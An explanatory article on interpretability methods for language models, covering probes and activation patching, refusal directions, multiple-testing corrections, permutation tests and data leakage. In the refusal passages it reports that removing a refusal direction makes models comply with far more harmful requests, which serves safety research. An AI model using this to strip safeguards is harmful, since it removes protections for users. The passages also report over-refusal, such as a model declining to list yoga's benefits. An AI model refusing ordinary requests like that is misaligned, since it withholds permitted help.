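# Statistical support and causal evidence in interpretability research

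## What is the difference between a pattern in activations and a cause of behaviour?

Interpretability research studies which quantities inside a neural network track which facts about the input, and how the network turns that input into an output. Most of the work now concerns large language models, which predict the next piece of a text and which developers train further into chat assistants. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model until its outputs are good, so developers end up with a working system but no description of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to supply that description. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, sets a demanding standard for success. It defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms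 to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal.

Researchers can gather evidence by recording a network's activations (its internal numbers) and looking for patterns that correlate with some property of the input or output. They can also change activations partway through a computation and observe the effect on the output. According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), correlational methods dominated the 2010s because they were fast enough for the large networks that had just arrived, and experiments on internal components became popular only around 2020.

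A chat model might refuse to write a defamatory article about a politician but agree to list the health benefits of yoga. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a concept of toxicity causes such a refusal, or only something that tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. The model would behave much the same on ordinary test questions in either case, but its refusals are likely to remain accurate on unfamiliar questions only if they depend on toxicity itself.

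### How a request passes through the model

The model first splits the request into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result. In the notation of Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, slightly simplified, a layer turns the vector x into a new vector in two steps:

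x̃ = x + Attn(x), and then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so anything one layer computes remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it out. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each possible next token, and then turns the logits into probabilities. A refusal typically begins with a token such as "I" (as in "I cannot") and a compliant answer with one such as "Sure", so the difference between those two logits is a usable measure of how close the model is to refusing.

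The same model and the same text give the same activations and logits, apart from tiny rounding differences in hardware. Randomness enters only when the program draws the next token from the probabilities, as Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) stress in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. Arditi and colleagues removed this randomness by always taking the most likely token.

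### Finding a pattern

Suppose a researcher runs several hundred requests through the model, notes which ones it refuses, and saves the residual stream at layer 14 just before the answer begins. The researcher then trains a probe on the saved vectors. A probe is usually a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and predicts "refused" if the total is high enough. If the probe does well on requests that were not in its training data, refusal is decodable from layer 14.

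The natural next step is to train one such probe per layer and plot their accuracies by layer. Suppose accuracy rises from 60 per cent at layer 2 to a peak of 97 per cent at layer 14, then falls slightly. This plot alone does not show that the model decides to refuse at layer 14, although it is very tempting to write that.

The plot does not support that sentence. Harmful requests may share vocabulary, and the probe may have learned to detect that vocabulary. An earlier layer may compute something else that independently affects both the activations at layer 14 and the refusal, in which case layer 14 does not cause the refusal. Or the information may be present in layer 14 without anything later using it. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) raises this last concern and adds that it is hard to separate what the probe has learned from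 what the model has learned. Higher accuracy does not resolve any of these problems, because even a probe that is always right shows only what an outside observer can work out from the activations.

### Changing the activations

An intervention is a deliberate change to activations during a run, and three kinds do most of the work in this field.

Ablation replaces a component's contribution with something else. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists the usual replacements: zero, the component's average value, random values, or the value from another input. The choice matters. If a component never outputs zero in normal operation, setting it to zero puts the rest of the network in an unfamiliar state, and the resulting damage may reflect that unfamiliarity rather than the loss of the component's contribution.

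Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations. Arditi and colleagues averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a candidate "refusal direction". They then added this vector to the residual stream at one layer while the model processed 100 harmless instructions. Chat models normally answer such instructions, but they refused them when the vector was added. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made models refuse far fewer harmful requests. Both effects held across 13 open chat models.

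The third kind, activation patching, replaces an activation with the one that the same component produced on a different input. Its effect has a compact formula:

effect of the patch = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))

Here x is the input the network is processing, say the yoga question, and x′ is a comparison input, say the request for a defamatory article. M is the component under study, which may be one attention head, a whole layer's output or a single direction in the residual stream. M(x) and M(x′) are the activations it produces on x and x′. Y(x, m) is the chosen output measure when the network processes x while the experimenter holds the component at the value m; for refusal it could be the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Sure". The first term is the measure on the patched run, in which the network processes the yoga question but the component is held at its activation from the defamation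 request. The second term is the measure on the ordinary run, since M(x) is what the component would have produced anyway.

For example, with invented numbers, a logit gap of −4 on the yoga question and +1 after the patch gives an effect of 5. If the defamation request itself gives a gap of +6, switching the whole input changes the gap by 10, and patching the component alone produces half of that change. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, reports effects as such fractions, with 1.0 for a patch that removes the whole original difference. The sign convention varies between papers. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) subtracts the ordinary run from the patched one, as here, while Mueller and colleagues do the reverse.

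The formula comes from causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect runs through an intermediate step. In the textbook case, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. Vig and colleagues applied the method to language models with the prompt "The nurse said that". GPT-2 small gave "he" a probability of about 3.1 per cent and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of roughly 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was about 13.1. The total effect of the edit is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. The indirect effect of a component is the change when the prompt still contains "nurse" but the component takes its value for "man". This is the patching formula with a proportional change instead of a plain difference. The direct effect is the change when the prompt is edited but the component keeps its "nurse"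 value. The two effects need not add up to the total in a non-linear network, and Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that they approximately did. In a related test of how the model resolves pronouns, intervening on only 10 of its 144 attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them.

### A variable that a probe can read and the network never uses

A very small network is enough to show how far the two kinds of evidence can come apart. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed one that takes three digits i, j and k and outputs their sum. It has three internal units:

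- h₁ = i + j
- h₂ = i + j + k
- h₃ = k

The output is 0·h₁ + 1·h₂ + 0·h₃, which is to say h₂.

Someone who did not know the weights might guess that the network adds the first two digits and then the third, as a person would. Probing seems to confirm this guess, because it finds both values needed for the second addition. A probe on h₁ recovers i + j without error, and a probe on h₃ recovers k.

For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. Setting h₁ to zero leaves the output at 6. If the guess were right, patching in 9, the value h₁ takes on (4, 5, 6), would change the output to 9 + 3 = 12, but it stays at 6. Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x)) is zero for h₁ for every pair of inputs, because the weight connecting h₁ to the output is zero. The same patch on h₂ changes the output from 6 to 15.

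In this example, probing ranks the units in the wrong order. For independent, uniformly distributed digits, a linear probe on h₂ explains only two thirds of the variance in i + j, because h₂ also varies with k. A search by probe accuracy for where the network computes i + j would therefore pick h₁, which has no effect on the output, over h₂, which determines it.

The example is artificial, and a sensible training process might not produce a network like this. It proves that decodability does not imply use, but only experiments can show how often trained networks ignore decodable information. Still, the example relies on something ordinary, a direction that later weights ignore. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes the general case, in which every later component's weights send a certain direction to zero, so a change along that direction alone has no effect on the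 model's predictions. A large network has room for many such directions, and a probe cannot distinguish them from directions that do affect predictions.

### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns which things occur together in recorded data. Intervention concerns what happens when somebody changes something. Counterfactual questions concern how a particular past case would have turned out had something been different. Evidence from one level does not generally answer questions on the next. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability claims need the language of causal inference, and works through the three levels using refusal as an example.

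| Level | Question about refusal | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go along with refusing? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal, or the model represents it there |
| Intervention | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them alters refusal under the conditions tested | Whether this is the refusal mechanism, and whether the result carries over to new kinds of request |
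| Counterfactual | On this one prompt, where the model complied with a harmful request, what change would have made it refuse? | This change would have produced a refusal in this run | Whether the same holds for any other input |

Most overstatement happens in the first row. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false findings in the field, describes it as a mismatch between what a study measures and what it makes a claim about. Its standard example is a study that shows information can be decoded from a model but reports that the model computes with it. To estimate how common such mismatches are, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind each. They judged that roughly half could be read as claiming a higher level than the evidence reached. This figure is rough because a language model did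 the initial annotation, the team checked only 12 of the papers against the originals, and much depends on whether verbs such as "encodes" are meant causally or are just how people in the field talk.

The third row is more contentious. Joshi and colleagues argue that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really intervention claims. On Pearl's account, working out a counterfactual takes three steps: infer the hidden circumstances behind what actually happened, make the change, and work out the result with those circumstances held fixed. They argue that activation patching performs only the second step.

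This seems too strict for the simplest case. In medicine, no one can observe what would have happened to a patient who took a drug if they had not taken it. Vig and colleagues point out that a network does not have this problem, since an experimenter can run the same sentence again under any intervention. The patched run therefore shows what the logits would have been on a prompt if one activation had been different. The input and the weights fix everything else, so there are no hidden circumstances to infer. Sampled text does need the extra steps, and Ravfogel and colleagues show how to carry them out. They treat sampling as adding a random number to each logit and picking the token with the largest total. They then infer which random numbers fit the text the model produced, and reuse those numbers in the altered model.

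Joshi and colleagues' caution is much more persuasive for questions about concepts than for questions about a single activation. Consider the question "Would the model have refused if it had regarded this request as harmful?" A patch answers it only if the patched activation represents perceived harmfulness and nothing else, which is usually what is in dispute. Ravfogel and colleagues found that standard interventions had considerable side effects. For instance, edits that targeted gender also altered completions unrelated to gender. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching a transformer amounts to a true counterfactual.

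### Why a network is easier to experiment on than a brain

Neuroscientists also have to tell patterns from causes, but with far worse tools. Brain scanners pick up an indirect, blurred signal, electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the cells, and researchers cannot restore a damaged region to measure it again. The subject is also never in exactly the same state twice. An interpretability researcher, by contrast, can record every activation, set any of them to any value, restore it, and repeat the run a thousand times with one thing changed. Geiger and colleagues call networks "completely closed and controlled systems", which avoid the usual problem in causal inference of important variables going unobserved.

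This advantage has limits. Measuring the exact effect of every connection takes two runs of the network per connection per example, according to Méloux and colleagues, so researchers often settle for faster approximations, which introduce their own errors. The deeper limit is that researchers can have access to every number without knowing which ones belong together, and a wrong grouping can still produce a striking result. Geiger and colleagues see the hard part as finding the high-level regularities among a mass of low-level details, any of which the experimenter can observe and manipulate.

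### Necessary and sufficient

Even a well-run activation patching experiment answers a narrow question, which depends on the direction of the patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda, 2024) describes two directions, using a clean input that produces the behaviour and a corrupted input that does not. In denoising, the experimenter copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, that activation was sufficient to restore it. In noising, the experimenter copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the original activation was necessary to maintain it.

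The two experiments can disagree. For example, a model might refuse if either of two components, A or B, signals danger, and both might do so on a harmful request. Copying A's signal into the run on a harmless request makes the model refuse, so A is sufficient for refusal. Copying A's quiet state into the run on the harmful request doesn't stop the refusal, because B is still signalling, so A is not necessary. If the model instead refuses only when A and B both signal danger, the results are reversed, because A's signal alone doesn't cause a refusal but silencing A prevents one. A researcher who ran only one of the two experiments could conclude that A is the key to refusal in one of these models and irrelevant in the other, and would be wrong about A's role in both.

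The case also shows that an intervention can have no effect for different reasons. Ablating h₁ in the toy adding network changed nothing because no later step uses it, whereas silencing A changes nothing here because B does the same job.

Arditi and colleagues ran both kinds of test on their refusal direction, adding it and removing it, and concluded that it was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. As a statement about their models and their prompts this is well supported, and it is a good deal more than a probe could have delivered. It does not follow that refusal is one thing inside the model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals over safety, over requests beyond the model's abilities and over requests too vague to answer. The directions differed from one another.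 Yet steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing when the model should and refusing when it should not. Sufficiency, in other words, belonged to many directions at once. (That several explanations can fit the same intervention data is a difficulty in its own right.)

The refusal direction is also different from a representation of harm. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises 2025 experiments in which Zhao and colleagues extracted one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the fixed tokens that follow it. Interventions showed that the two directions work separately, and that a model may still represent a request as harmful when a manipulated prompt suppresses its refusal. A probe for harmfulness could therefore still score well on requests that the model no longer refuses.

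### Three statistical terms

The effect of a patch on a single pair of inputs can be measured exactly, but claims about refusal in general require statistics. Méloux and colleagues point out that the effect varies with the inputs the researcher chooses, so an average over 100 pairs only estimates the average over all the requests users might send. Probe accuracies are estimates in the same sense.

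A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. It is not the probability that the finding is false.

A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for the true quantity. The method behind a 95 per cent interval produces ranges that contain the true value in 95 per cent of repeated samples.

An effect size measures how large a difference or association is, such as how many percentage points more accurate a probe is than guessing, or how much a patch changes the logit gap.

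A probe that classifies 58 of 100 requests correctly, where guessing would get 50, has an effect size of 8 percentage points. The p-value is about 0.13 and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 48 to 68 per cent, so the probe may be no better than guessing. With 5,800 correct out of 10,000, the effect size is the same, but the interval shrinks to between 57 and 59 per cent and the p-value falls far below one in a billion. The larger sample makes it almost certain that the probe picks up some pattern in the activations. The probe is still weak, though, and without an intervention on the activations, the result doesn't show that the pattern affects the model's behaviour.

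## How can noise look like a significant activation pattern?

To make a statistical point, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead Atlantic salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling. The scanner estimates activity in small cubes of tissue called voxels. Their paper, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, reports testing 8,064 voxels for a difference between the periods with photographs and those of rest. Sixteen voxels passed at p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

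At a threshold of 0.001, about one in a thousand tests of pure noise will pass, so 8,064 tests should produce about eight false positives. Sixteen voxels passed, which is more than expected, but neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, partly because the software blurs the image, so false positives tend to occur in clusters. Once the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even with the error rate relaxed to 25 per cent.

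The mistake was common at the time. In the full 2010 paper, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of the 260 brain-imaging studies in the 2008 volumes of *NeuroImage* had not corrected for multiple tests. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 presenters had. Many researchers relied instead on a stricter threshold and a minimum cluster size, which is roughly the filter the salmon data had passed. The study won an Ig Nobel prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how the field thinks about corrections.

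### An untrained language model

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on a neural network. It uses an untrained version of BERT, an early transformer language model, with random weights, so the network cannot have learned anything about sentiment. The network processed 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. The study averaged the activations over each sentence and reduced every layer to its principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. It then tested each component in each layer for a correlation with the label. Many passed at p < 0.05. The study deliberately omitted any correction for multiple testing to show what a careless analysis would return, and the paper says these correlations would probably not survive one.

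The arithmetic is easiest to follow with raw activations instead of components. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 768 activations per token in each, so testing every activation separately takes 12 × 768 = 9,216 tests. If no activation is related to sentiment, about 0.05 × 9,216 ≈ 461 will still pass at p = 0.05. A heat map with those 461 cells coloured looks like a finding, and some of the cells would look impressive individually. With 300 sentences, a correlation of only 0.11 is enough to pass, and the strongest of 9,216 chance correlations would typically be about 0.22.

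An untrained network differs from the dead salmon because its activations still depend on the words it receives, and "awful" appears more often in negative reviews. A simple probe on the same random BERT predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences the probe had not been trained on. That result may reflect real information in the input, so correcting for the number of tests would not remove it. A comparison with randomised networks is needed instead.

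### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 9,216 tests, each p-value has to fall below 0.05/9,216, or about 0.0000054. With 300 sentences, that requires a correlation of about 0.26. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, and 9,216 chances of 0.05/9,216 add up to 0.05. The correction therefore keeps the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false positive among all the tests, at or below 0.05, however the tests are related.

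Holm's version gives the same guarantee and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction controls something else, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results a study declares. The procedure has three steps:

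1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank k the limit (k/m) × 0.05.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit, and declare that result and every result above it in the list.

Suppose a researcher tests ten layers and gets the invented p-values below, with three more above 0.2.

| Rank | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Bonferroni (limit 0.005) | Benjamini-Hochberg |
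|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | declared | declared |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | declared | declared |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | no | declared |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | no | declared |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | no | declared |
| 6 | 0.035 | 0.030 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.035 | no | no |

Seven layers pass without a correction, two with Bonferroni, and five with Benjamini-Hochberg. Under Benjamini-Hochberg, the layer at rank 3 exceeds its own limit but still passes, because a layer further down the list is within its limit. Software usually reports the same decision as an adjusted p-value. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which runs many permutation tests on language models' preferences, gives the formula, which multiplies each p-value by m, divides it by its rank, and then takes the smallest result at that rank or any later one. Rank 3 gives 0.053 before the last step, but rank 4 gives 0.0475,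 so the adjusted value for rank 3 is 0.0475 and the layer passes.

The 5 per cent is an average over many hypothetical repetitions of the study, so any particular list of five layers may contain two false ones. The guarantee is much stronger when there is nothing to find, because every declared result is then false and the procedure limits the probability of declaring any to 5 per cent. This makes it a fair test to apply to scans of a dead fish.

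The choice of correction depends on how the researcher will use the results. Someone screening thousands of activations to find a few dozen to patch can accept some false positives, since the patching experiment will expose most of them. If a paper's main claim rests on one layer, a false positive there would undermine the claim, so the analysis needs to control the family-wise error rate.

Related tests cause problems for both corrections. Bonferroni remains valid but becomes too strict. Bennett and colleagues make this complaint about voxels, and it applies at least as strongly to neighbouring layers of a transformer, which share most of the residual stream. Tests at layers 14 and 15 are almost the same test, but Bonferroni counts them as two. The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee depends on how the tests are related. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis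 Testing*, one of the earlier attempts to treat interpretability as a multiple-testing problem, note that the guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. For all other cases, they point to the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which divides every significance threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For 9,216 tests, this makes it almost ten times stricter.

### Shuffling the labels

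All of these corrections take p-values as given, but a probe's accuracy doesn't come with one. The textbook formulas assume a simple statistic with a known distribution, and the score of a probe that someone has trained, tuned and tested over several splits of the data is nothing of the kind. A permutation test gets round this by producing the chance results directly. For the refusal probe, the researcher shuffles the "refused" and "complied" labels among the requests, retrains the probe on the shuffled labels and records its accuracy. After B shuffles,

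p = (1 + number of shuffled results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1)

Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator prevents a p-value of zero. If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, the real labelling is just one more shuffle, and each of the B + 1 results is equally likely to be the largest. The real result is therefore the largest with probability 1/(B + 1), so the p-value should never be smaller than that. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows what happens without the added 1s in a genetics example with 30,000 genes and 1,000 shuffles for each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 genes will have a real result larger than all their shuffled results and get a p-value of zero. These p-values stay at zero after any correction for multiple testing, because multiplying zero by 30,000 still gives zero.

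With the 1s in place, the test can have the opposite problem and miss real patterns. Suppose a researcher probes all 32 layers of a model and runs 100 shuffles at each. The smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099, but the Bonferroni threshold for 32 layers is 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. No layer can pass, even one where the probe never makes a mistake. The researcher would need at least 639 shuffles per layer, or at least 184,319 per activation for BERT's 9,216 single activations.

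*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes at 20 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B to predict whether the model, given a request that put values in conflict, was about to ask a clarifying question or give a substantive answer. From layer 16 onward the probes beat all 200 shuffles, and in the later layers their balanced accuracy was 83 to 87 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. But the smallest p-value that 200 shuffles can give is 1/201, about 0.005, and a Bonferroni correction over 20 layers requires 0.0025. The probes miss that threshold because there were too few shuffles, so missing it is not a reason to doubt the signal.

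A planned analysis can avoid this problem. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tests ablations by comparing each chosen direction with 500 random ones from the same layer, which allows p-values as low as 1/501, or about 0.002. It applies Holm's correction to its eight main tests, which requires the smallest p-value to be no more than 0.05/8, or about 0.006, so a real effect can pass. Interventions need these corrections as much as probes do. A researcher who patches every attention head in a model and lists those with p < 0.05, without correcting for the number of tests, repeats the error from the salmon example.

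### Comparing with the largest score

Running more shuffles gives p-values finer resolution, but the Bonferroni correction is still too strict when layers are related. A better solution is for the researcher to change what they record from each shuffle.

Noise, after all, has a best layer too. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes to tell whether language models had answered medical questions correctly. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. With shuffled labels the average over all layers was 0.488, as it should be. But the best layer in each shuffled analysis averaged between 0.54 and 0.58, depending on the style of the text, and in one case reached 0.622. Someone who scans all the layers, reports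 the highest score and compares it with 0.5 is giving chance too little credit. (The real labels gave 0.71 to 0.77, so this particular finding is in no danger.)

To correct for this, the researcher can shuffle the labels once, rerun the analysis at every layer with that same shuffle, and keep only the largest score. Repeating this 100 times gives 100 largest scores, and the researcher compares each layer's real score with all of them, using the same formula as before. If the real score at layer 14 exceeds all 100, its p-value is 0.0099. The threshold is now 0.05 because the comparison already corrects for testing 32 layers: each shuffle's largest score was also chosen from 32 layers.

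*Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a paper on brain-imaging statistics, explains why this controls the family-wise error rate: at least one false positive occurs exactly when the largest score passes the threshold. Using the same shuffle for all layers also preserves the relations between them. If layers 14 and 15 are near copies, they remain so in every shuffle, and the second adds almost nothing to the largest score. The test therefore corrects for roughly as many separate chances of a false positive as the layers provide. Brain-imaging researchers have used this method since the 1990s, and *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) is their standard introduction to it. As in brain imaging, researchers should first put all the layers on a common scale if scores vary much more by chance in some layers than in others, as raw patching effects may. Otherwise,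 the noisiest layers will supply most of the largest scores.

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, applies the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, using 45 pairs of statements, one true and one false, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". At each of 29 layers, the analysis finds the main direction along which the two statements in a pair differ, then tests how well that direction separates true from false in pairs not used to find it. To estimate what chance alone would produce, Vicidomini randomly swapped the "true" and "false" labels within pairs, repeated the 29-layer scan and kept the best score, 200 times over. These best scores averaged 0.588, and one in twenty exceeded 0.664. With the real labels, the best score was 0.938, giving p = 1/201. A best score of 0.65 would have failed this test, even though it is well above the chance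 level of 0.5.

### Ten thousand tokens from fifty answers

So far we have assumed that the observations are independent, meaning that the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in another. Interpretability data often violate this assumption badly, because a single text supplies hundreds of tokens, each with its own vector.

Paul Bogdan, a neuroscientist who also works on interpretability, recorded the residual stream at layer 10 of a small reasoning model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, at every token while the model answered 50 exam questions. This gave more than 10,000 vectors. Bogdan split the vectors at random into five parts, trained a simple linear classifier on four of them to identify which of the 50 answers a token came from, and tested it on the fifth, repeating the process until each part had been used for testing. The classifier was right over 90 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent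 for guessing. The. figure was so high that Bogdan suspected a bug, but a different kind of classifier was still right 65 per cent of the time.

The tokens of each answer therefore share features that identify that answer. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the model represents its own uncertainty, and trains a probe on the same 10,000 vectors to predict whether the final answer is correct. All the tokens of an answer have the same label. If the probe can identify answer 17 and was trained on some of its tokens, labelled wrong, it will label the remaining tokens correctly without having learned anything about uncertainty. The test tokens are new, but they come from answers already used in training. This passage of information from test data into training is called leakage.

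Dependence distorts p-values as well. The earlier example of a probe with 5,800 correct out of 10,000 assumed independent requests. If the 10,000 items are instead tokens, 200 from each of 50 answers, the evidence is much thinner. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations they are worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of tokens, n is the number per answer, and ρ is the correlation between two tokens of the same answer in whether the probe gets them right. With ρ = 0.5, a made-up but plausible value, the effective number is 10,000/100.5, or about 100. The result is then about as strong as 58 correct out of 100, which chance could explain. The salmon analysis had a similar weakness. It treated 140 scans taken a few seconds apart as independent observations and did not adjust for the correlation between successive scans.

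### Keeping each answer in one piece

Grouped cross-validation fixes leakage by assigning whole answers, rather than individual tokens, to the training or test set. The probe is then tested only on answers that were not in its training data, so recognising a particular answer cannot improve its score. The probe may still learn peculiarities of individual answers, because grouping changes only how it is tested. Taking fewer tokens from each answer can therefore produce a better probe.

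The repair changes some results much more than others. In one of the most extreme cases, *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects its own first version. A probe was trained to tell from a model's activations which of two replies a person had preferred. For each pair of replies, the data contained the difference between their vectors and the same difference with its sign reversed. A random split often put one in the training set and the other in the test set, and the probe scored 84.5 per cent. When both were kept in the same set, it scored about 61 per cent.

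A second probe in the same study, which judged replies one at a time, scored 21.75 per cent, far below chance. Leakage also explains this result. About three quarters of the test replies had their partner in the training data, with the same conversation before it and the opposite label, so the probe tended to give the test reply its partner's label, which was wrong. A score well below chance is therefore as good a warning of leakage as an implausibly high one. The first version of the paper had treated the low score as evidence that the model stores preference only as a comparison between replies. The corrected probe labels about 55 per cent of single replies correctly, and Kirin has withdrawn that argument. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes the same problem with another set of paired examples, where accuracy at layer 8 rose from 24 per cent to 56 per cent after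 the data were split by pair.

At the other extreme, *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) probed Qwen2.5-3B for reasoning errors and grouped all variants of a problem together as a check. The AUROC was 0.996 with grouping and 0.995 without. Researchers can't tell beforehand whether grouping will matter for their dataset, and it takes only one line of code, so there is little reason to leave it out. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) suggests a quick test of whether the activations can predict the identity of the source, which is what Bogdan's classifier checks.

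Near-duplicates that nobody has grouped together can end up in both the training and test sets and inflate a probe's score. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a control in which the probe should have found nothing but scored almost perfectly. Some of the activation vectors were bit-for-bit identical, with copies in both sets. Keeping all copies of a vector in the same set removed the leak.

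The other fix is to reduce each response to one value before analysing the data. Bogdan and colleagues did this when comparing two measures of how the sentences in a model's reasoning relate to each other. They had 20 responses, with between 1,000 and 40,000 values for each measure. Pooling all the values would have produced a tiny p-value whether or not the measures were really related. Instead, they computed one correlation per response and found that 18 of the 20 were positive. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 4 times in 10,000, so a real effect can still be detectable after nearly all the apparent data is removed.

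A permutation test also has to shuffle labels by whole answers, giving all the tokens of an answer the same new label. If it shuffles the labels of individual tokens, tokens from the same answer can get different labels. Probes trained on those labels can't use fingerprints and score around 50 per cent, while the real probe still uses them and looks highly significant. When whole answers are shuffled, the shuffled probes score almost as well as the real one under a leaky split, which exposes the problem. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) follows this rule with a classifier that has four possible labels. For each scenario in the training data, it swaps the labels according to one random scheme, which it applies to every item in the scenario. It then retrains the classifier, and repeats the whole procedure for a total of 1,000 runs.

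Shuffling whole answers also shows when there is too little data. With six answers, three right and three wrong, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. A probe scores the same when "right" and "wrong" are swapped, so these give only 10 distinct results, and the p-value cannot fall below 0.1, even if the six answers contain thousands of tokens.

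## What should a probe or feature result be compared with?

A probe that beats every shuffled analysis has picked up a real association between activations and labels, but that association may not reflect anything the model learned. For example, the activations of the untrained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews.

"Better than chance" therefore depends on what the researcher means by chance. Every null model keeps some parts of the original analysis and removes others, and a result that beats it is evidence only about the parts removed. In the table, an embedding is the vector a model assigns to a token before any layer processes it.

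| Comparison | What it keeps | What a better score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | The proportions of the labels | The probe's predictions are informative |
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the whole analysis | Activations and labels are associated |
| Control task | A fixed label for each word | The probe does more than memorise words |
| Embeddings alone | The words, before any processing | The layers make the property easier to read |
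| Randomised weights | The architecture and the input | Training makes the property easier to read |
| A model without the behaviour | The prompts, and some ability to process them | The activations reflect more than the prompts reveal to any model |

The accuracy a probe can get by guessing depends on how common each class is. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Llama 3.3 70B asked a clarifying question on 42 of 100 prompts and did something else on the other 58. A probe that always predicted "something else" would be right 58 per cent of the time. The study therefore reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two groups, on which that probe would score 50 per cent.

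### Control tasks

Many early probing studies tried to predict a word's part of speech from a model's activations. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of "walk", which is usually a verb, so a probe could do well by recognising the word and memorising its usual tag. Shuffling the tags would not expose this, because it gives "walk" a random tag at each occurrence. Probes trained on the shuffled tags then have nothing to memorise and fall to chance level, whether or not the real probe relies on memorisation.

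Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a comparison in which memorising still works and grammar is useless. They gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag and kept it for every occurrence, so "walk" might be a preposition wherever it appears. The probe can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. They call the gap between the two scores selectivity:

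selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018 that is not a transformer. These are the percentages for its first layer:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
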